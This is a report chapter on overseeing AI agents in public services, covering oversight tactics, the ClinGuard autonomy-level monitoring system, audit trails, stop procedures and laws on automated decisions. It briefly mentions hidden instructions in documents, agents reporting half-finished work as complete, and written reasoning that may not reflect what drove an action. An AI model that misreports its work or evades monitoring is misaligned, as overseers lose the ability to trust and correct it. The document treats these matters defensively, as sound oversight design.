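A department that can't rely on reviewers to catch every mistake can still decide where an agent must stop and what its tools allow. Safin and Balta describe six tactics for setting these limits. Checkpoints, escalation and delegation to sub-agents affect an agent's autonomy, while tool provisioning, tool fencing and write staging affect its agency.

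### The six tactics

A checkpoint is a point where the workflow always stops so that a person can approve, reject or correct the work. Safin and Balta suggest one at any step that needs review regardless of how good the agent's output is. In the county's bowel screening programme, for example, every batch of letters might wait for the nurse to review it. Because the stop doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, it can catch mistakes the agent hasn't detected, and an auditor can see in advance where reviews happen. A checkpoint fails if the reviewer approves the work without reading it, or if the review comes too late, as when the nurse checks the letters but never sees who is missing from the list.

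Escalation hands a case to a person only when the agent or a rule finds it uncertain, contradictory or out of scope. If a patient's record shows the same test as both completed and cancelled, the agent can ask the nurse instead of guessing. This saves much of the reviewing when most cases are easy, but it depends on the system detecting the hard ones. An agent that confidently enters another patient's result in the file will not stop to ask. Safin and Balta warn that frequent or vague escalations also reduce people's trust. A nurse who is only asked to "please review" has to go back through the whole file, but she can check a specific problem if she is told that two laboratories disagree.

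A workflow can escalate uncertain cases to the applicant instead of an official. Safin and Balta's funding tool matches applicants to public programmes. When it cannot confirm that an applicant is eligible for a programme, it still shows the programme, with a note saying so. Applicants may spend time on applications that fail, but they don't miss a grant because the tool wrongly guessed they were ineligible.

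In delegation to sub-agents, an agent passes a well-defined part of the work to a second agent instead of a person. It is the only one of the three autonomy tactics that reduces human involvement. Delegation can make the workflow safer because each agent can have a narrow job and few tools. The county's letter-writing agent, for example, needs only a name, an address and a due date, so it is never given a diagnosis that it could disclose. But errors are harder to trace when several agents handle a case, and an agent summarising another's work can leave out doubts. The log therefore has to include what each agent passed on, as well as the final result.

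Tool provisioning means choosing which tools the agent has. The county's agent cannot mark anyone as up to date without a tool for writing to the health record, whatever it concludes. The same model can have read-only access in one department and write access in another. This tactic tends to fail gradually, for example when someone grants write access for a two-week trial and nobody withdraws it.

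When an agent needs a tool that can do more than the task requires, tool fencing limits which records the tool can reach or which values it accepts. A fenced mailing tool might send letters only to patients on the screening register, with a limit of one per person per month and 200 a day in total. Because the tool itself makes these checks, it rejects a forbidden request even if the model has misinterpreted its instructions or somebody has hidden new ones in a document. Fencing doesn't prevent mistakes within those limits. The funding tool runs its eligibility rules in a sealed environment so that they can't reach other systems, but the rules could still wrongly exclude every small charity.

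Write staging saves a change as a draft or pending entry before it becomes final. If the agent wrongly marks a patient as up to date, a nurse can discard the entry and the authoritative record stays unchanged. Some record systems have no draft state, so the department has to build a separate holding area, which adds delay. Staging gives little protection if pending entries become final after a few days without review, or if other software already treats them as true.

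The tactics can partly make up for one another, because an agent with less agency can safely have more autonomy. The county might let its agent propose record changes without asking first, provided that each change stays pending until a nurse confirms it and the fence stops the agent from using codes that permanently exclude someone from screening, like those entered by mistake in Scotland.

### When sending needs approval

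Safin and Balta's document-sorting agent, which emails incoming documents to the responsible unit of a public organisation, uses five of the six tactics. It handles each item in this order:

1. The agent reads the case records and document details through the organisation's existing software. A fence blocks it from changing anything outside the sorting and sending process.
2. A tool that the designers added extracts the text from PDFs, emails and receipts.
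3. One sub-agent summarises the item, much as the organisation's experts read the title and skim the text before deciding.
4. A second sub-agent combines the summary with the results of the organisation's existing classifiers, which are machine-learning models that assign documents to units. It writes a justification for the proposed unit.
5. Another added tool emails the item to that unit, with or without an expert's approval.

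In the last step, an expert originally read the proposed unit, the summary and the justification before confirming each email. As the classifiers improved, the designers replaced this checkpoint with escalation, so an item now needs approval only if the classifier's confidence falls below a set threshold. They also considered write staging, but would have used it only if the agent had written to an official case record.

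This sequence is sensible, although Safin and Balta don't give the threshold or error rate that justified dropping the checkpoint. Each confirmation had also shown whether the classifier was right, so dropping the checkpoint ended a useful measurement. An organisation that does this needs to keep checking a random sample of the items it sends without approval.

The classifier's confidence may not be a sufficient test either. A receipt sent to the wrong unit wastes a minute of someone's time, but an appeal against a benefit decision might sit in the wrong inbox until its deadline has passed. The organisation could send every appeal to an expert, however confident the classifier is, and apply the confidence threshold only to the rest.

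The justification speeds up an expert's review, and Safin and Balta also rely on it for the audit trail. It deserves some caution, though, because the agent that writes it did not make the classification. It is at best a plausible account of why the classifier chose that unit.

### Asking caseworkers at the right moment

Nava PBC, a US company that designs digital public services, built an agent that fills in online benefit applications in California. A caseworker reviews and submits each application. One problem was how often the agent should interrupt the person using it. According to Nava Labs, the team behind the tool, 20 public-facing staff at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission were to test it from February to June 2026. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports that the project had a $1.5 million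 grant from Google. It also notes that US states with more payment errors will have to cover a larger share of food-benefit costs, so agencies have a financial reason to want accurate forms.

Nava PBC's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* describes an agent that asks for missing information in a single list at the start, to avoid interruptions later. While filling in the form, the agent stops only when it would otherwise have to guess something important, such as the client's income or social security number. At the end, it presents the whole application for review. Caseworkers had told the designers they would not use a tool that added redundant typing and checking. The designers also worried that too many requests would lead to rubber stamping.

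In the final review, each field has a label showing where its value came from. If the agent inferred the value, the label also gives the reason. As long as the labels are right, a caseworker can safely skim a date of birth that came from the client's file and spend more time on a household income that the agent inferred.

The caseworker can also press "Stop" or "Take control" at any moment. Planned stops cover only the situations designers expect, and a client may unexpectedly mention a second job during an interview. Nava found that caseworkers were more comfortable letting the agent work when they could always interrupt it. Nava counts how often they press the buttons as a sign of trust and accuracy, but a week without anyone pressing "Stop" could mean that the agent is doing well or that caseworkers have stopped watching.

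An early version showed caseworkers everything the agent wrote about its own work, which confused them more than it reassured them. The designers replaced this with a status light and a list of actions that is closed by default. They also removed the word "I" from the agent's messages, partly because it made it less clear that the caseworker is responsible for the submission.

Nava's toolkit gives no error rates, review times or comparison with forms that staff fill in by hand. It is useful evidence of what caseworkers will tolerate, but not of whether the final review catches mistakes. The setting is also unusually favourable because the client is often present and can correct a wrong answer before anyone submits the form, whereas the county's patients find out about an error when the letter arrives.

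### Raising and withdrawing autonomy

A department can vary an agent's autonomy by task and over time. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that grants autonomy for each task separately and withdraws it when warning signs appear. The system is designed to coordinate patients' care, for example when a hospital patient needs a place in a nursing home. The agent can propose an action but has no means of carrying it out. Separate software checks the agent's proposals and carries out only those that pass.

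The software makes five checks in a fixed order. It confirms that the agent has permission to use the patient's data, that each claim points to a source, that the hospital's policies allow the action, that nothing is missing or inconsistent, and that a named person is responsible. It stops at the first failure and either returns the proposal for revision or blocks it and alerts someone. In one example, the agent proposes sending a patient's papers to a nursing home without a required screening form. The software holds the papers back and drafts a task for staff to obtain the form.

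ClinGuard has three levels of autonomy:

- Level 0, shadow mode: the agent drafts actions, but none of them take effect.
- Level 1, approval for every action: a person must agree before anything happens.
- Level 2, bounded action: the agent completes certain low-risk administrative actions without approval.

A level applies to one task in one hospital unit under one version of the workflow. In the nursing-home example, sending the papers can qualify for Level 2 if all the checks pass, but a person must always confirm the choice of home. The county could let the agent send ordinary reminders at Level 2 while keeping changes to the health record at Level 1.

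A task can move to a higher level of autonomy when few actions need reversing, the rate of blocked proposals is stable and the work is on time. It moves down automatically after near misses, delays, widening gaps between patient groups or an unusual pattern of approvals. Wu and colleagues want a failed delivery or a cluster of blocked proposals to lower the level within seconds. Slower signals, such as worse results for patients who speak another language, are assessed over a longer period, seven days by default.

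For the slower signals, the system keeps a running total, which helps to distinguish a lasting change from a single bad week. Suppose the county normally gets 2 complaints per 1,000 letters each week. The system adds up the complaints above an allowance of 3 and sounds an alarm when the total passes 5. Three weeks in a row with 5 complaints bring the total to 6 and set off the alarm. One week with 7 brings it only to 4, and it then falls by 1 in each normal week.

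The system also monitors whether the checker has started approving proposals too readily. It calculates *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is the share of proposals that received a particular verdict. If 95% pass and 5% go back for revision, *H* is about 0.20. If everything passes, *H* is zero. A low value can also mean that the agent has learned the local rules, so Wu and colleagues compare it with the unit's normal level in shadow mode. They also want an alarm if every proposal passes when nobody has recently changed the policies.

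ClinGuard has not been used in live care. Wu and colleagues tested a prototype on old and synthetic patient records, and three of the five researchers have applied for a patent on the methods. The checks took about a tenth of a second of the roughly 25 seconds needed for each proposal, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to leave them out.

The tests of accuracy are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues deliberately damaged proposals in five ways, such as inventing a policy or reporting half-finished work as complete. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 damaged proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real ones. Most of the misses among the synthetic patients came from one type of fault, missing paperwork, which was hard to detect because the undamaged proposals lacked the same paperwork. The faults also came from the system's own list of checks, not from real incidents.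 No proposal reached approval in any of the tests, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the results show that the prototype can block bad actions but not that it lets good ones through.

A planned trial at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, would start each hospital unit in shadow mode and then require approval for every action. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the trial would not go on to test bounded action, the level at which an automatic downgrade matters most.

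The downgrade also works only when a problem leaves a trace, and a false "up to date" entry may leave none. The department would need to compare a sample of "up to date" entries with the laboratories' own results and treat a mismatch as a reason to lower the level.

### What the audit trail contains

An audit trail should let someone who was not involved reconstruct what happened, on what basis and under whose authority. The table below lists the fields this requires, with an invented entry for one letter from the county's screening programme.

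| Field | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What started the work, and when | Monthly search for overdue patients, 2 November 2026, 08:00 |
| Data seen | The information the agent received, including failed searches | Patient 20418, aged 58. Last stool test 14 September 2025; no colonoscopy on record. Laboratory A: no newer result. Laboratory B: no reply |
| Rule and version | The written rule that applied at the time | Bowel recall rule 4.2: write to patients who are overdue; if a laboratory does not reply, ask a nurse |
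| Model version | The model and its instructions | Model release 2026-09; letter instructions, version 11 |
| Tool calls | Each request to other software, and the response | Read health record: succeeded. Searched laboratory A: succeeded. Searched laboratory B: failed three times. Saved draft letter: succeeded |
| Proposed action | What the agent put forward | Send a reminder with the sentence "Your doctor recommends this test" |
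| Final action | What took effect | Reminder sent without that sentence |
| Approver | Who decided, with what authority and why | Nurse 07, authorised for screening letters. Phoned laboratory B, which had no result. Found no doctor's recommendation in the record |
| Time spent | How long the review took | 6 minutes (11:40 to 11:46) |
| Notice to the person | What the person was told, when and how | Letter posted 3 November. It explains that software selected her from her health record, and gives a phone number for corrections |
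| How to undo | What staff can reverse, by when and how | Cancel in the mail queue before 09:00 on 3 November. After that, phone the patient. No change to the health record |

Most of these fields also appear in ClinGuard's records. Wu and colleagues add the options that the agent rejected and the exact version of the software that checked the proposal. Their list has no field for how long the approver spent, so an auditor can't tell a six-minute review from a one-second click. It also omits what the patient was told, so nobody can tell whether the patient had a chance to object.

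The entry keeps the proposed and final actions apart because the difference between them is evidence of how well the agent performs. If nurses delete the same false sentence from 40 letters in a month, the department should change the drafting instructions. A log that contains only the final letters would hide these errors. The entry also records the failed search, because "no recent test" alone would not show whether laboratory B had no result or never responded.

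An agent's written reasoning can't serve as the whole record, because it may not reflect what produced an action. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Other software therefore has to log the agent's inputs and actions as they happen. The mailing service can record every letter it accepts, and the health record system can log every change, whatever the agent reports. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. The department can keep the written reasoning as further evidence, and any mismatch between it and the independent log is worth investigating.

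The log also needs protection from later changes. In ClinGuard, each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. But an administrator with enough access could still delete the latest entries, or replace both the log and the software that checks it. Wu and colleagues therefore also require storage that nobody can overwrite, a read-only copy for the institution's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest code to an outside party.

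A hash can prove that a document hasn't changed, but nobody can recreate the document from it, so the department also has to keep the data the agent saw or a way to retrieve that exact version. This creates a second store of sensitive health information, so the department should limit who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

The county's audit trail should list everyone the agent considered and the rule that excluded each person it left out, because a log of actions alone would omit those people. An auditor could then pull every patient excluded because of a recorded test and check whether the tests exist. The trail would still omit anyone who never entered the search, as happened with the English registration fault. To find those people, the department has to compare the agent's starting list with an independent one, such as all the patients registered at its clinics.

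### Who answers for the agent

Someone has to read this log and have the power to act on it. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies about how those agencies oversee digital projects. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and some could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when specific changes arose, such as a new type of data or a new feature. Oversight largely ended once the units had given their approval.

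That arrangement works reasonably well for software that behaves the same way until someone changes it. An agent can meet a new situation on any day, with no new feature to prompt a review. If staff had to refer every new situation to a separate compliance unit, the communication alone would overwhelm both sides. Agents also work across departments. The county's agent uses health records, a mailing service and an appointment book, which may belong to three different teams. Each team might assume that another is watching the whole process.

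The officials often described their dealings with compliance units as adversarial, and some reduced a project's scope before those units saw it. They reported better results when compliance experts joined the project's steering team. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that a central unit should coordinate oversight while the department that uses the agent does most of the daily supervision.

They also identify two problems with this. Many staff already have heavy workloads and limited digital skills, so supervising an agent may add to their burden. People who work with an agent every day may also come to see cases the way it presents them, so the central unit has good reason to keep some oversight of its own. The evidence comes from only six officials, all recruited through a course that the lead researcher coordinated, and it mostly concerns ordinary digital projects. But agents are unlikely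 to be easier to oversee than the simpler systems the officials already struggled with.

In the county, each person could be responsible for what they can control. The screening manager would own the agent, approve its rules and set the level for each task. Hill suggests that a manager in this position approves a policy for a whole class of actions, then must test it through monitoring and exceptions. If rule 4.2 is wrong, the manager would answer for it, not the nurse who followed it. The nurse would answer for her own approvals, but only where she had the time and evidence to judge them. The technical team would answer for the tools, the fences and the log. A central reviewer who does not report to the screening manager would read samples of the log and could lower any task's level.

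An agency with many agents also needs a list of them. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes a register that gives each agent a named owner and a defined scope. Under this proposal, an agency that retires an agent also cancels its credentials, so that its permissions don't remain active after the project ends. In the paper's simulations, the full scheme reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. The simulations used assumed event and detection rates, so this is a projection and not evidence from real hospitals. About 80% of the benefit disappeared in simulations where adoption of the scheme stalled.

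### Stopping the agent

A department needs several ways to stop an agent, because switching everything off can also do harm. A nurse who sees one wrong letter should be able to hold it. If several letters contain the same error, she should be able to switch the task back to requiring approval for every action. If the agent is writing to the wrong patients, anyone on the team should be able to stop the whole workflow. The technical team can also cancel the agent's credentials, which works even if the agent's software no longer responds to commands.

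Stopping new actions doesn't deal with those already under way. ClinGuard's emergency switch took less than a thousandth of a second in tests, but the county's letters might already be at the printer, or an agent might have booked a colonoscopy without yet recording it. Under the stop procedure, staff should therefore empty the mail queue, list half-finished actions from the log, and complete or reverse each one. Restarting should be harder than stopping, so the owner should first find the cause, test the correction on past cases and run the task in shadow mode for a while.

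By default, ClinGuard also authorises no changes if it can't confirm which policy applies or write to its log. This is the right default for screening reminders, which can wait a day, but it could be dangerous for an agent that alerts doctors to abnormal blood results, because a broken log would also stop the alerts. For urgent work like this, staff need a manual procedure they have practised and an up-to-date list of open cases they can access without the agent.

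### Reporting incidents

An incident report should cover near misses as well as harm. ClinGuard can produce one automatically whenever it blocks a serious error or lowers an agent's autonomy. The report states the severity, a short account of what happened, the reason for the block, the policy versions and a recommended next step for staff. It refers to the protected records instead of repeating the patient's history, so the hospital can share it more safely.

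Automatic reports cover only the errors that the software detects. Patients, relatives or colleagues usually notice the rest, so receptionists need a simple way to file a report too. If a widow phones about a letter addressed to her late husband, the receptionist should apologise and open an incident, and someone should look up the log entry. If the agent relied on a register of deaths that had not been updated since August, staff can search for every letter that used the same data and contact the other families before they call. If the department corrected only the husband's record, it would probably send more such letters the following month.

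### Letting people challenge the result

People affected by an action need a way to challenge it without understanding the system behind it. Each notice should explain what the department did and which facts it relied on, and give contact details for someone who can change the outcome. A call centre that can only pass messages back to the agent is not enough.

The person who handles the challenge should not be the one who approved the action, and should start from the original evidence instead of the agent's summary. Otherwise the second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake. If the dispute is about stopping a benefit, the agency can keep paying until the review is finished. The agency should record the outcome in the same audit trail and count a successful challenge as an incident. If ten people win on the same point, there is probably a fault in a rule.

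People who receive no letter have nothing to dispute, so the county could let any resident phone or look online to see whether they are on the screening list, when their next test is due and which past result that date is based on. Someone who never took the listed test would notice the error at once, even though neither the nurse nor the agent had any reason to flag it.

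## What does the law let a machine decide alone?

Most legal systems let a machine make some official decisions alone, but they set the limits differently. In European and British data-protection law, the limits depend on whether a person was involved in the decision, and in German and Finnish administrative law, on how much judgement it takes. Canada's rules, the EU's AI Act and US federal policy add duties as the potential harm grows. Some American health-care rules let software approve a request but not refuse one.

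An invented case shows how much the legal answers differ. An agency pays a woman a monthly disability benefit for a back injury. Its agent reviews her case and stops the payment, either because she didn't return a form or because a letter from her clinic suggests that her back has improved. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on automated decisions with credit scores and fixed-rule software in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to an agent.

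### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a disability payment, for example, has legal effects.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The first two rarely help a benefits agency, because a benefit is not normally a contract and someone who depends on a payment can hardly refuse freely. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises the automated decision. Because the woman's case involves health data, that law must also serve a substantial public interest. Governments do not always check carefully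 that they have a legal basis, and Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years without one.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, extended Article 22 to some systems that only give advice. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not say which data it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the decisions.

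The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, holding that the score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA would not have counted as a decision-maker and the lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. According to the EU court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court then had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception.

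The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a public body can breach it even if the person affected never complains. A law that authorises automated decisions must, the court said, give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their view and to challenge the result, even though Article 22 spells out these rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

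If an agent recommends stopping a payment and officials almost always agree, the recommendation could itself count as the decision under this reasoning. That is less certain when the agent and the official belong to the same agency, because the court was partly concerned about a gap between two organisations, and an official can often look up what a colleague's system relied on. An agency that buys its agent from a vendor and can't see how it works is in much the same position as OQ's lender.

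The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that the Commission's proposal would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and that member states left this change out of their first compromise draft. A June note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the planned GDPR amendments, none of which concerns automated decisions. Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament should agree its own position in February, and negotiations will follow. Article 22 therefore stands for now and seems likely to survive.

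Britain has loosened its version through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the relevant part of which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person affected, let that person make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

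The change makes little difference to the woman with the back injury, because the Act still requires either explicit consent or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest for decisions that use health data. A legal basis may already exist, because Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. But Parliament passed that provision when computers making these decisions applied fixed rules, and probably no one had in mind a system that interprets a clinic's letter.

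### Meaningful human involvement

An agency can avoid most of these restrictions by involving a person, so their reach depends on what counts as involvement. Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of things like a person's health or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

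LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for British public bodies, describes proper review as timely, competent and more than a token gesture. Similarly, guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

In the disability case, an official is meaningfully involved if they open the clinic's letter, check the post log for the missing form and can keep the payment going, but probably not if they see only "form not returned: stop payment" and release 400 such cases with a click. The test concerns what the official does, so just adding an approval button is not enough. The agency would need evidence such as review times and how often officials catch planted errors.

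It also matters when a person is involved. A person who hears the woman's appeal provides one of the safeguards, but the original decision was still automated. The decision was probably still automated even if a manager approved the agent's instructions months earlier, because the manager knew nothing about her case.

A human on the loop is harder to classify. The British Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. Under that test, a payment decision would not be entirely automated if an official watching a dashboard could have stopped it. Ordinary public bodies have to show meaningful human involvement, and an unused opportunity to intervene is unlikely to be enough.

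Human-on-the-loop operation can therefore be good practice in one country and legally risky in another. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives it as an example of suitable oversight for agents. An EU agency that used it to stop disability payments would probably be making solely automated decisions, and would need a law that allows them.

### Decisions that involve discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room for judgement that courts review only in part). The first condition resembles the GDPR's. The second excludes some decisions from full automation even if the system is very accurate.

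Legal discretion is a poor measure of how difficult a decision is or how likely a machine is to get it wrong. Under Germany's Social Code, an authority *may* withdraw a benefit from someone who fails to cooperate, so in the disability case an official has to weigh the circumstances before stopping the payment over a missing form. The woman might have been in hospital when the form arrived. Medical improvement is much harder to judge than a missing form, but once it is established that she no longer meets the conditions, the authority generally *must* end the benefit for the future. Section 35a could therefore leave room for automating the medical decision while ruling out automation for the missing form.

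Section 35a would not apply to her, because the Social Code has its own procedural rules. Section 31a of its tenth book allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the person provides and that the automated process would miss. This fits her situation better, because an ambiguous clinic letter is a reason to involve an official, and so is a note explaining that she was in hospital. But if the agent has to notice the reason, the protection depends on how reliably it escalates such cases to an official.

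Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 to permit automated decisions, and its test depends more on how difficult the case is. An authority may automate a matter that needs no case-by-case consideration. If parts of a matter do need it, an official must assess those parts before the authority can automate the rest. In the disability case, an official could decide whether the woman's back had improved, and software could then calculate the final payment and issue the decision. A person who receives an unfavourable automated decision must generally be able to request a correction free of charge.

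The Finnish law also requires automated decisions to follow processing rules that the authority has written in advance. The NHS's screening invitations, which follow fixed rules, fit this requirement much better than an agent does. A language model that reads a letter and concludes "improved" is not applying a written rule in any ordinary sense. An agency could still let the agent collect the documents and use conventional software for the decision itself. The agency would lose some flexibility, but an official could explain the result by pointing to the rule.

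### Duties that grow with the impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department answers a questionnaire about the system, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and its score determines one of four levels:

| Level | Expected impact | Score | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
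| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Up to 25% | The system alone |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system alone |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Over 75% | A person makes the final decision |

Stopping a disability payment seems to belong at level III, since its effects can be serious and hard to reverse. But the level depends on the whole questionnaire, which also gives credit for precautions such as consultation and data-quality checks. If a department earns at least 80% of the available credit, the assessment deducts 15% from its impact score. A system that scores 55% would then fall below 50%, and a human would no longer have to make the decision. Careful preparation may well prevent errors, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a claimant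 when one happens.

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as "high-risk", including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and health services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Systems for triaging emergency patients and ranking emergency calls are also high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

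Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so an agent that stops payments under competent supervision could comply with it. The agency would still have to satisfy the GDPR.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them just before the deadline. They will now apply to listed uses such as benefits from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into other products, and explains that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The delay may improve compliance, but an agency that starts using an agent now has more than a year before Article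 14 applies. Until then, the GDPR and national law are the main constraints.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, classes a use of AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. It covers access to government benefits, among other areas. Federal agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for such uses. They must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people affected access to human review and a chance to appeal.

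An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system for that purpose, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum would cover the Social Security Administration's disability payments, but not a county's screening programme. It is executive policy, so a later administration can replace it without a vote in Congress.

Canada's directive is the only one of the three that reserves some final decisions for a person. The AI Act and the memorandum mainly regulate how an agency builds, tests and supervises the system. Which approach protects claimants better depends on how well people make the decisions. A careful test that reveals a high error rate in one group of claimants could prevent more harm than having a person approve every case. But tests happen only occasionally, and a person deciding a case can respond to something unusual in it.

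### Approving but not refusing

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law does not stop software from approving a request.

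Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, applies a similar rule in its WISeR model, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, meet Medicare's coverage rules. A licensed clinician must decide any request that appears not to qualify. The doctor who requested the treatment can resubmit the request.

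These rules make sense where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. Letting software handle approvals also gives most patients a quick answer and leaves clinicians more time for the other cases. Utah went further and waived some of its rules so that an AI system could renew prescriptions.

Requiring a human to make each refusal does little if that person barely reviews the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. SB 1120 requires a professional to consider the individual patient but sets no minimum review time.

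Another problem with approve-only systems is that clinicians know every case they see has failed to get automatic approval, even if the software makes no recommendation. A department could mix in some unlabelled cases that the agent would have approved and check whether reviewers treat them differently. Under WISeR, companies also have a financial incentive for their clinicians to refuse requests, because Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings from care it doesn't cover.

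SB 1120's ban on delay may be the part of the law most useful to other services. Without it, an agent could comply with the rule against refusals by leaving doubtful requests in a queue. For someone waiting for a disability payment, three months without a decision has much the same effect as a refusal, except that there may be nothing to appeal.

### The disability payment under each rule

The table applies the main rules to the woman's case as if they all covered her benefit, although California's law covers only health insurance.

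| Rule | May the agent stop her payment alone? | May it decide alone to continue the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a law authorises it, with safeguards and a substantial public interest | Probably on the same conditions |
| UK Act of 2025 | On similar conditions, because the case involves health data | On similar conditions |
| Germany, section 35a | Not over the missing form; possibly for medical improvement, if a law permits it | Yes, if a law permits it and there is no discretion |
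| Finland | Only under rules written in advance, after an official has assessed anything that needs judgement | Same |
| Canada's directive | Not at level III or IV | Same |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if people can oversee and stop the system | Same |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, with testing, oversight and access to an appeal where appropriate | Same |
| California's rule, extended to benefits | No | Yes |

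The laws disagree most clearly over favourable decisions. Under the Californian approach, the ideal agent continues payments itself and sends every proposed refusal to an official. That arrangement could still be unlawful under the GDPR, because Article 22 covers decisions with legal effects and makes no exception for favourable ones. An agency could argue that continuing a payment changes nothing and so isn't a decision, but that argument wouldn't work for approving a new claim. In Britain, the 2025 Act's rules for the police cover only decisions with adverse effects, while its rules for everyone else also cover favourable ones.

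The rules also differ in how they treat an official's approval. If an official reads the file and agrees to stop the payment, Article 22 probably no longer applies, and the decision meets the Canadian and Californian requirements for a human decision. The AI Act and the US memorandum would still require oversight and testing, because the agent's output plays a large part in the decision. Requiring both seems right, given how often reviewers follow bad advice.

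US constitutional law also governs when a person must get a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could stop Social Security disability payments before a full hearing if the person had notice, a chance to respond and a hearing later. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government.

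This is close to the cost model for deciding when a person should review an agent's action. It also means the answer can change with the technology. The court in *Eldridge* relied partly on the view that medical decisions are based on fairly reliable written reports by doctors. If an agent often misreads those reports, the risk of error is higher, and the case for a hearing before the payment stops is stronger.

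### Many small decisions

The rules on automated decisions work best when there is one decision to examine. An agent reviewing the woman's case might take 30 steps before anyone considers stopping her payment. It might choose which records to search, fail to recognise her badly scanned form, label the clinic's letter "improved", and decide not to send a reminder. None of these steps changes her legal position, but together they may determine what the official sees and therefore what happens to her. Safin and Balta warn that as agents act more independently, the chain of responsibility linking a decision to a human becomes longer and harder to follow.

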